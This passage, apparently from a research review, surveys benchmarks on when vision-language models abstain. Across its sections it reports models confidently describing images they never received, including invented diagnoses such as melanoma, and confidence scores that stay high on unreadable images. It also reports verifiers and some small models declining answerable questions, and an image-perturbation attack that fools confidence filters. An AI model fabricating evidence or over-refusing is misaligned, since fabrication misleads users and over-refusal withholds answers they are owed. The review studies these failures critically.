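Madhusudhan and colleagues built MM-AQA by taking answerable questions and changing something the answer depends on. Of MM-AQA's 2,079 questions, 553 are exam questions from MMMU in ten subjects, mostly in science, engineering and medicine. The other 1,526 are about long documents.

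The benchmark uses 22 alterations, 13 for the exam questions and 9 for the documents. A language model first judges how much each exam question depends on its image. Questions that need the image can then be paired with a damaged image, while the others get a change to the text. This step is needed because blurring an image doesn't affect a question that can be answered from the text alone.

The table groups the alterations into eight families. The last column shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer when the prompt stressed the consequences of errors and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

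| Part | Family | Example | Questions | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Missing visual information | Black rectangles cover at least 70% of the image | 80 | 26.2% |
| Exam | Occlusion | Heavy blur or near-total darkness | 60 | 43.3% |
| Exam | Unanswerable rewriting | The question mentions something that is not in the image | 65 | 78.5% |
| Exam | Ambiguity | The question allows two methods that give different results | 48 | 45.8% |
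| Documents | Evidence removal | Half of the relevant pages are missing and the rest are cropped | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents | Evidence corruption | Numbers in a table are wrong | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | Contradiction | An added note contradicts the question | 85 | 37.6% |
| Documents | Outside the document's scope | The question asks about a year that the document does not cover | 54 | 64.8% |

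Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that a model tends to abstain when something is obviously missing, such as a page, but tries to work around damaged evidence. The large differences within each part support this conclusion, although several families have fewer than 100 questions.

The note added to create a contradiction leaves the original evidence intact, so a model that trusts the document over an unexplained note may be behaving sensibly. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a question is unanswerable.

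### Quality checks by related models

Altering a question doesn't always make it unanswerable, so Madhusudhan and colleagues check each altered question. A VLM first tries to answer it, and the question fails if the model answers with medium or high confidence. Two VLMs then judge each remaining question. It stays if both call it unanswerable, and it is altered again if both give a justified answer. If they disagree, a person decides. The process discarded 12% of the exam questions and 17% of the document questions.

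The checking models come from the same families as the models later tested on MM-AQA. Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the check partly circular. It probably makes the benchmark easier for those families, because the check removes questions that both checkers wrongly classified as answerable. As an independent check, three human annotators examined samples of 200 questions from each part and confirmed 98% of the "unanswerable" labels.

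Low abstention rates are more striking because models from the same families had labeled most of these questions unanswerable when used to check them.

### The trade-off between accuracy and abstention

The standard prompt asks for an answer with a brief explanation and doesn't mention abstention. The stricter prompt warns that any wrong answer could have "extreme negative impacts" and that the user will be imprisoned and fined for mistakes. It also tells the model to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. Because the stricter prompt adds both the threat and the instruction to abstain, comparing the two prompts can't show which addition changes the model's behaviour.

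A third approach adds a verifying agent, which reviews the first agent's answer and can replace it with "I Don't Know". It is instructed to treat approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining. It must also abstain when it judges the answer wrong, even if the evidence is complete, so some of its abstentions are due to suspected errors in the reasoning.

Each cell below gives the share of answerable questions answered correctly, then the share of unanswerable questions declined.

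| Part and model | Standard prompt | Stricter prompt | Standard prompt with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7%, 1.2% | 59.7%, 41.7% | 38.2%, 82.9% |
| Exam: GPT-5 | 68.3%, 4.9% | 61.8%, 37.2% | 53.6%, 61.7% |
| Exam: Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0%, 4.0% | 47.3%, 18.2% | 36.0%, 56.2% |
| Documents: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3%, 17.0% | 64.6%, 71.2% | 46.2%, 85.2% |
| Documents: GPT-5 | 62.9%, 2.0% | 61.2%, 53.5% | 55.8%, 69.4% |
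| Documents: Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 58.2%, 3.6% | 59.8%, 37.9% | 45.0%, 64.4% |

The stricter prompt reduces accuracy only a little, while the verifier reduces it much more, especially with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Approximate counts from that model's exam results show what the user gains and loses.

| Setting | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 182 | 368 | 3 | 67% |
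| Stricter prompt | 179 | 255 | 119 | 59% |
| Standard prompt with verifier | 115 | 79 | 359 | 41% |

About 150 of the 359 abstentions with the verifier were on answerable questions. If the first agent was as accurate as the model alone, the verifier blocked correct answers to nearly half of these questions (about 67) and wrong answers to the rest (about 82).

Compared with the stricter prompt, the verifier loses 64 correct answers and avoids 176 errors. This is worthwhile if an error does more than about 0.36 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. But 46% of these exam questions are unanswerable. On the answerable ones alone, the verifier still loses 64 correct answers and avoids only about 71 errors, which raises the threshold to about 0.9. A verifier that helps on MM-AQA could therefore be a poor choice for users who mostly ask answerable questions.

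The trade-off between accuracy and abstention remained when the agents had more discussion. When Madhusudhan and colleagues allowed up to three rounds with the standard prompt, GPT-5's accuracy on answerable exam questions rose from 53.6% to 59.1%, but it declined 45.8% of the unanswerable ones, down from 61.7%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the exam questions with a single prompt instructing it to work out which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer. Without a verifier, it answered 64.3% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 62.8% of the unanswerable ones. On the documents, the figures were 46.4% and 82.8%, so the gain in abstention still came with a large drop in correct answers.

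### Overconfident answers on MM-AQA

Madhusudhan and colleagues report results at different cut-offs on their 1-to-5 confidence scale, from which readers can calculate how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently answered an unanswerable question under the standard prompt.

| Cut-off for "confident" | Exam questions | Document questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 73.5% | 47.3% |
| 5 only | 41.1% | 23.4% |

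These overconfidence rates are percentages of the unanswerable questions. Among answerable questions, the model gave a correct answer with the top score of 5 on 47.7% of the exam questions and 60.1% of the document questions. On the exam part, the top score was therefore almost as common for answers without sufficient evidence as for correct ones. The top score was more informative on the document part.

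### The estimated human score

Madhusudhan and colleagues score models with their version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which random abstention scores zero. They estimate that human experts would score 0.83, averaged over the two parts. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a verifier, scored 0.34 with its best prompt for each part.

The expert score is an estimate, since no person took the test. It assumes that experts would answer 78.9% of the answerable exam questions and 90% of the answerable document questions correctly, decline 98.5% of the unanswerable ones, and never abstain needlessly. The 98.5% seems high, since Madhusudhan and colleagues cite a human error rate of about 10.5% on unanswerable questions in a text benchmark. Using that error rate lowers the estimate to about 0.77. The gap remains large, but testing people would provide better evidence, particularly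 because experts also abstain when they don't know an answer.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer models, which may abstain at different rates.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The benchmarks differ in what a model has to notice, whether the prompt suggests abstention, and whether some of the questions are answerable. VAD-R, the last in the table, is He and Chen's own benchmark.

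| Benchmark | What the model has to notice | Does the prompt offer a way to decline? | Answerable questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | Unsuitable options or a mismatched image | Yes | Yes, in pairs |
| HumbleBench | Four false options | Yes, "None of the above" | Yes |
| MoHoBench | A question that the picture cannot settle | No | No |
| MM-AQA | Missing, damaged or conflicting evidence | Only in some versions | Yes, about 55% |
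| VAD-R | A detail that the photograph does not show | Only in one version | Yes, half |

VAD-R gives the clearest evidence about prompt wording because He and Chen tested the same 300 questions with two prompts. One contained only the image and the question. In the other, they asked, "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?"

| Models | Prompt | Answerable questions accepted | Unanswerable questions declined |
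|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | Question only | 100.0% | 11.4% |
| Eight open models | Asked to judge | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Three closed models | Question only | 98.0% | 16.3% |
| Three closed models | Asked to judge | 68.4% | 94.9% |

The change is partly because the closed models were more willing to decline, and they rejected almost a third of the answerable questions when asked to judge. But they also got better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the share of correct decisions rose from 57.2% to 81.7%. A benchmark that asks "Is this answerable?" therefore measures an ability that models may not use when someone just asks them a question. The lower figures are probably more relevant to ordinary use.

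VAD-R has its own selection effect, because He and Chen removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. A model therefore can't rely on the hints that real questions may contain. A human expert who checked 100 of the test questions found that 93 had correct annotations.

A benchmark needs answerable questions to detect a model that always abstains. On MoHoBench, a model that replied "I cannot tell" to everything would have a perfect refusal rate. MM-UPD prevents this by pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable version and reporting dual accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both right. A model that always abstains or never abstains has a dual accuracy of zero. If the results for the two kinds of question were averaged instead, the model that always abstains would score 50%.

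If the two versions of a paired question look different, the difference can reveal which one is unanswerable. He and Chen trained a small classifier on the internal signals of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict whether a question was answerable. In absent answer detection, it was right 99.8% of the time without the image, presumably because the unanswerable version has one fewer option. TUBench makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a classifier given only the image was right 99.7% of the time.

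Given these results, a high abstention score on these questions is weak evidence that a model compared the question with the picture. The results don't prove that the tested models used such clues, because the classifier learned the clues from labelled examples.

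## Experiments that remove or degrade the image

When an experimenter removes or damages an image but keeps the question the same, the wording gives no clue that the question has become unanswerable. The experimenter also knows roughly when the model should abstain. Without an image, a question about what the image shows has no answer, so any confident description is an overconfident error. If fog gradually hides an object, the model's confidence should fall along with its accuracy, and it should be abstaining by the time its answers are no better than guesses.

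### Descriptions of images that do not exist

For *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. This benchmark, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The researchers call a reply a mirage if it describes visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. The model invents the whole picture in a mirage, whereas an ordinary hallucination adds something false to a real one.

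The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. Every question was unanswerable, so this figure is the overconfidence rate for unanswerable questions only, counting a reply as confident if it expressed no doubt.

The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas number plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, with the textbook features of each.

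GPT-5 also judged the replies, and a reply counted as a mirage unless GPT-5 flagged it for mentioning a missing image or expressing uncertainty. GPT-5 was not asked whether the reply described anything visual, so a confident reply without any description would have counted too. The rates for single categories are very rough, because one reply changes them by ten percentage points.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports similar behaviour when a model receives a useless image instead of none. Across ten base models, 45% to 88% of replies to invalid images, such as blank ones or unrelated scans, were mirages before corrective training.

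### How the prompt and the interface change the rate

Asadi and colleagues repeated the Phantom-0 test with a type of instruction that evaluators often use: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models, even though the instruction could have drawn attention to the missing image.

The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. The line was false, so the test partly measured whether a misleading prompt would affect the models' answers. But software that passes images to a model may add such a line automatically, and the image can still fail to reach the model.

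The same companies' chat apps flagged missing images more often than the models did through an API. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. Adding the false attachment line to a message in the apps raised the mirage rate again, so the safeguards seem to depend on the prompt too. The 60% figure is probably too high for someone who forgets to attach a photograph in a chat app. It is more relevant to a hospital system that sends scans to a model without anyone checking that they arrived.

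The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a skin photograph, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common replies, but more replies named a disease than said "normal" or gave no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt may have contributed to these diagnoses, because it asked for a "final diagnosis" and said that an image was attached.

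### OpenAI's missing-image test

In a similar test for the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Without the images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This large apparent improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December with GPT-5.2, reports how often two later reasoning models tried to answer.

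| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes the 88.8% rate to GPT-5.2 putting the required format ahead of abstaining. A model told to output only an integer can't write "there is no image" without breaking that rule. This explains much of the rate, but GPT-5.2 also answered 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. GPT-5.1 answered at the same rate under both formats, so a strict format doesn't force a model to invent an answer.

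The system card classifies these replies as deception, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions to the user. The overall deception rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, even though the model became more likely to describe missing charts.

It is less clear whether GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5. GPT-5's 9% is the rate of confident answers, while GPT-5.1's 34% is the rate of attempted answers, and OpenAI may have changed the prompts between the two tests. GPT-5's 9% is far below its mirage rate on Phantom-0, so the rate depends on the questions and the prompt as well as the model.

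### How much benchmark accuracy survives without images

Models can answer correctly about images they have invented. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six well-known benchmarks with and without the images or videos, keeping the prompts the same. On average, each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy when the images or videos were removed. The share kept ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark and was highest for medical questions.

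The table shows three of the benchmarks, using the researchers' published counts for three of the models. MMMU-Pro has university-level exam questions, MedXpertQA-MM has medical ones and MicroVQA has questions about microscope images. The last column gives accuracy with images on the questions that none of the three models could answer without images.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Accuracy on the remaining questions |
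|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 15.4% |
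| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy that images added. These counts contradict that claim for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, the model scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

The 63% of its accuracy that GPT-5.1 kept without images includes lucky guesses. The researchers used a version of MMMU-Pro with four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.1 scored 22.9 points above that level without images and 51 points above it with them. It therefore kept 45% of its above-chance accuracy, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

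Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, the model beat every leading multimodal model and the average radiologist. The comparison with radiologists is unequal because the model had been trained on the benchmark's patterns and they had not. Still, the result shows that a system can get a top score on ReXVQA without access to the X-rays.

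### What this does to confident correct answers

A model's confident correct answer may not depend on the image. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with images and 47.9% without them. Because these percentages add up to 123.9%, it must have answered at least 23.9% of the questions correctly both times, and it can have done so for at most 47.9%. So of the questions it got right with images, it also got between 31% and 63% right without them.

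A model that answers from the text can therefore have a low overconfidence rate on a benchmark whose answers can be guessed from the questions, and a much higher rate on pictures that contradict expectations, such as the dogs with five legs.

The model may still have used the image in some of these cases. Someone who guesses that a banana is yellow will give the same answer after looking at it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a reply alone doesn't show whether a model used the image it received, so the study compares replies with and without the image and treats the result only as a proxy. Asadi and colleagues likewise do not claim that models never use images.

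### Why it is hard to filter out text-based answers

To find questions that give away their answers, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower than when they omitted the image without comment. The model did better without the notice in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Designers who rely on asking the model to guess would therefore miss some questions that it can answer without the image.

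The researchers suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in a benchmark when it behaves as if an image were present, but guesses more conservatively when told there is none. Gemini 3 Pro's results support this: when tested without images, it scored higher if the prompt named the benchmark. However, the researchers did not examine what happens inside the models and ran the guessing comparison on only one.

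The proposed B-Clean method removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions on the three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them.

Random guessing would account for much of that reduction. If three models guessed independently on a benchmark with five options per question, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions ($1 - 0.8^3$), or 58% with four options. B-Clean would therefore discard around half of the questions even if every one required the image. Asadi and colleagues accept that high removal rates do not show that a benchmark is bad.

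The filter also changes what scores on the remaining questions mean. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero after cleaning, because the filter would remove every question it got right. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing with five options. On many of those questions, it probably gave the same wrong answer with the image as without it.

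### Measuring fog in metres

Real images are more often poor in quality than missing. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) tested five small open VLMs, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, on 1,000 photographs with artificial fog added in measured steps. Each photograph had a red box around one object, such as a car, and the model had to choose what it was from four options. The researchers drew the box after adding the fog so that the fog would not obscure it.

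They used a standard physical model of fog, in which the brightness $I$ of each point is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}.$$

Here $J$ is the point's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $z$ is the distance to the point and $V$ is the visibility, which is the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. The quantity $t$ is the share of the point's light that gets through the fog. For something 13.8 metres away, the median distance in these photographs, $t$ is 42% at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres and 0.1% at 7.8 metres.

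The researchers started at a visibility of 250 metres and halved it seven times, ending at 1.95 metres. At each level they recorded the model's answer, its internal confidence, its verbalized confidence and whether it abstained when a separate prompt offered a fifth option. The main wording of that option was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and another was "I don't know".

The results for Qwen3-VL-2B show the pattern.

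| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Verbalized confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

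With thickly fogged photographs, the model's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, but its internal confidence stayed at about 80% and its verbalized confidence at 90%. Both were almost the same for a plain grey image (82% and 90%), which gave the model no evidence.

### The blind spot

Fauzan and Surya summarise the delay between failing and showing doubt in one number. They find the visibility $V_{\text{acc}}$ at which accuracy is halfway between its clean value and chance, and the visibility $V_{\text{aware}}$ at which a sign of doubt has moved halfway to its own limit. For confidence the limit is chance, and for abstention it is 100%. The blind-spot width is then

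$$W = \log_{10}\frac{V_{\text{acc}}}{V_{\text{aware}}}.$$

A positive $W$ means that accuracy falls to its halfway point in thinner fog than internal confidence does. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the halfway point for accuracy is 62%, which it reached at a visibility of 12.4 metres. The halfway point for internal confidence is also about 62%, but confidence never fell that far, so $V_{\text{aware}}$ must be below 1.95 metres and $W$ is at least $\log_{10}(12.4/1.95) = 0.80$. After accuracy reached its halfway point, the fog would have to become at least six times thicker for internal confidence to reach its own.

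A program estimated the distances in each photograph. If all its estimates were double the true distances, both visibilities in metres would be wrong by the same factor, but their ratio $W$ would stay the same.

At 1.95 metres, all five models were at or near the chance level of 25%.

| Model | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Verbalized confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
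| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 68% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 84% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 38% | unreadable | 100% | 100% |

SmolVLM2's confidence followed its accuracy, but the model abstained too often to be useful. It chose "too unclear" for 96% of the photographs without fog, although it identified 85% of the objects when it had to answer.

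The study also counts the answers given with an internal confidence of 90% or more at visibilities of 15.6 metres or less, in fog and in a similar test under simulated water. Qwen3-VL-2B gave 4,112 such answers out of about 8,000, and 55% of those 4,112 were wrong, so about 28% of all its answers were overconfident errors. The rate was about 24% for Gemma-4-E2B and 11% for InternVL3.5-2B. InternVL looks much worse by its verbalized confidence, which averaged 93% at a visibility of 1.95 metres in fog. Given that average, at least 41% of its answers there were overconfident errors at a cut-off of 80%.

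Internal confidence still ranked answers well in light fog. Qwen3-VL-2B's AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 metres, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. The last figure was unavoidable, because no score can separate correct answers from errors when every correct answer is a lucky guess, but the confidence scores did not have to stay so high.

### How much the wording of the abstention option matters

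For the four confident models, the "too unclear" option worked much better than either confidence score. Its blind-spot width in fog was between −0.21 and −0.06, so these models began to abstain slightly before their accuracy collapsed. The "I don't know" option worked about as well for Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, but Qwen3-VL-2B began choosing it later, with a width of 0.18. Under simulated water, Qwen3-VL-2B never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of the questions, even when its accuracy was at chance.

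Early abstention loses some correct answers. At a visibility of 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B identified 74% of the objects when it had to answer, but chose "too unclear" for 64% when that option was available. The two groups must overlap, so the model declined at least 38% of all questions despite being able to answer them correctly.

Telling two of the models to give a low confidence score if the image was too unclear did not help. At 1.95 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B's verbalized confidence averaged 96% and InternVL3.5-2B's averaged 90%. The models could apparently choose a sentence saying the image was bad more easily than they could give a low score for the same reason.

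The type of question made an even bigger difference. In a second task, the researchers asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a car. The four confident models could again say that the image was too unclear, but at 7.8 metres they did so for at most 10% of questions, compared with at least 85% in the first task. At 1.95 metres, they answered "no" to nearly everything, usually with an internal confidence close to 100%. The correct answer to half of the questions was "no", so their accuracy was 50%. "No" may have meant that no car was visible, which would be true in thick fog. Fauzan and Surya therefore consider the four-option task a better test of confidence.

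ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, has five levels of fog, which Fauzan and Surya estimate correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. All five models stayed within five points of their clean accuracy at every level and began to fail only in thicker fog, so standard robustness tests could miss these failures entirely.

The fog was artificial and evenly spread. The study did not test people, so we don't know how often a careful human would abstain at 15.6 metres. The lack of a human comparison hardly matters at 1.95 metres, where the models did no better than with a blank image. Larger models may behave differently. Qwen3-VL-4B was the only confident model whose verbalized confidence fell much, to 61%, but the researchers tested it on only 400 of the photographs and do not attribute the difference to size.

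### When video, sound and text disagree

Evidence can also be clear but contradictory. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* starts with a video, a sound recording and a text about the same subject, such as a dog barking or someone playing a guitar. Each of its 255 questions requires the model to recognise the subject and recall a fact about it. The researchers then replace one, two or all three of the inputs with material about something else. They tested ten multimodal models on two sets of questions, one made with real recordings and the other with AI-generated ones.

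The table gives abstention rates for the AI-generated set, averaged over the ten models. The human column shows how often annotators judged abstention to be correct.

| Inputs replaced | Human annotators | Models, answering directly | Models, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| One | 0% | 10% | 6% |
| Two | 1% | 24% | 19% |
| Three | 98% | 52% | 45% |

The models abstained too often when one original input remained and too rarely when none did. The first fault is debatable, because abstaining can be reasonable when three inputs conflict. With two inputs replaced, a model might receive a picture of a bell, the sound of a dog and a text about a guitar. The annotators still expected an answer if one option had more support than the others, which usually happened because the remaining original input matched an option.

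Step-by-step reasoning made eight of the ten models abstain more like humans overall, mostly by reducing needless abstentions, but it often reduced justified ones too. Gemini 2.0's accuracy on the unaltered questions rose from 90% to 96%, while its abstention rate with all three inputs replaced fell from 81% to 51%.

Reasoning also pushed internal confidence towards 100%. With all three inputs replaced, the eight models that exposed their token probabilities averaged between 68% and 97% when they answered directly. After reasoning step by step, six of them averaged 98% or more, including Phi-4, which chose the right response only 25% of the time. Part of the increase probably comes from how the score works. Once a model has written several sentences in favour of option B, the letter B is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The score then measures how well the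 final letter fits the reasoning, so it is a poor guide to whether the evidence supports the answer.

The models also relied unevenly on their inputs. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the video and almost nothing for the sound, although people could recognise the subject about equally well from each. The texts may still have been easier for models to use, and real contradictions are usually subtler than replacing a dog with a guitar. Removing the multiple-choice options also lowered two Qwen models' accuracy, by 25 points on the unaltered questions and by more than 60 points when two inputs were replaced.

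## Tests of whether confidence follows the evidence

Calling an answer "confident" assumes that its confidence score reflects how well the evidence supports it. The fog experiments cast doubt on this assumption because some scores stayed high after the objects had become invisible. Other researchers have tested it by changing a model's reasoning, input image or internal states and recording whether the score changes.

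### Changing the reasoning behind an answer

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* examines whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning it has just written. Most of the experiments use Qwen3-VL-4B and VL-Calibration-4B, a version of it trained further to make its confidence match its accuracy. Each model describes the picture, reasons about the question, gives an answer and rates its confidence from 0 to 10.

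The researchers swapped one part of a response for a different version and kept the rest. They then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the swap changed the probabilities that the model gave to each possible rating. The divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and the researchers treated 0.1 or less as practically no change. The table shows how often the divergence was that low on four sets of maths problems with pictures.

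| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The last row is the most surprising, because a model judging a particular answer should usually change its rating when the answer changes. The first row is less clear, since two different descriptions can be equally accurate. The extra training made less difference in larger versions of the models. In the versions with 8 billion parameters, replacing the description had practically no effect 64–73% of the time before the training and 70–79% after it.

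In another experiment, the researchers hid part or all of the response from the model when it rated its confidence. Average confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75% of the text, but rose again when they hid all of it. The model could still see the question and the picture, so it may have been rating how easy the problem looked.

The models' own expressions of doubt had little effect on their confidence either. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's responses and 57.2% of VL-Calibration-4B's. The researchers measured confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence changed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for VL-Calibration, and it didn't fall consistently in either model.

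The usual measures do not reveal this problem. In the table below, "effect of reasoning" is average confidence with the response visible minus average confidence with it hidden. "Effect of an error" is how much confidence falls when the response contains a false visual detail, a mistake in the reasoning or a wrong final answer, averaged over these three types of error.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Effect of reasoning | Effect of an error |
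|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

The trained models are much better calibrated, and their confidence is better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Yet their confidence is slightly higher without access to their own reasoning, so they may be estimating it largely from the question. Such estimates can be useful, and an AUROC of 0.77 is a real improvement, but they would probably fail on questions that look easy and contain a trap, such as a request to count the legs of a five-legged dog.

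The small effect of an error on confidence is partly defensible, because the researchers kept the correct final answer when they put a mistake into the description or the reasoning. A model that checked the answer for itself could reasonably stay confident. A wrong final answer is a fairer test. Unless one of the other two kinds of error raised confidence, a wrong answer lowered VL-Calibration-8B's average confidence by at most 0.195 (three times 0.065), which is still a small drop for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

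### The same answer with a different score

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested whether a model's confidence score can change while its answer stays the same. They kept the model and the question fixed and made small changes to the image, rejecting any that altered even one character of the answer. They tried to lower the model's confidence in its correct answers and raise it in its wrong ones.

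They tested this on seven internal confidence scores, four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions. With the original images, the median AUROC across the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. With the altered images, it was never above 0.09, so wrong answers nearly always had higher scores than correct ones. When the attacker didn't know which answers were correct, the attack lowered the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two scores tested.

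These results show that an answer does not determine its confidence score. The model can answer "soccer" with high confidence for one version of a photograph and with low confidence for another that looks almost the same. Most of the reversal remained even when the researchers kept the model's probabilities for every possible next token close to their original values.

The experiment shows what an attacker with full access to a model can do, so it doesn't measure how confidence behaves on ordinary photographs. The original AUROCs suggest that internal scores are fairly informative in normal use. But the result matters for any system that filters answers by confidence. Under attack, one filter that normally let through 10% of wrong answers accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The main results leave out stated confidence, so they do not show whether it is equally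 easy to manipulate.

### Token probability against stated confidence

Two confidence scores for the same answer can also disagree without any tampering. Dang and colleagues compared token probability with stated confidence on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC for token probability, then for stated confidence, in four of their seven models.

| Benchmark | MiniCPM-V-2.6 | InternVL2.5-4B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
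|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general) | 0.90, 0.75 | 0.89, 0.57 | 0.89, 0.73 | 0.90, 0.46 |
| MMStar (general) | 0.71, 0.55 | 0.67, 0.52 | 0.70, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.44 |
| ConBench (general) | 0.70, 0.63 | 0.82, 0.61 | 0.83, 0.65 | 0.86, 0.36 |
| ScienceQA (science) | 0.99, 0.53 | 0.93, 0.79 | 0.99, 0.88 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 0.86, 0.65 | 0.86, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66 | 0.88, 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro (university exams) | 0.44, 0.58 | 0.32, 0.78 | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.57, 0.72 |

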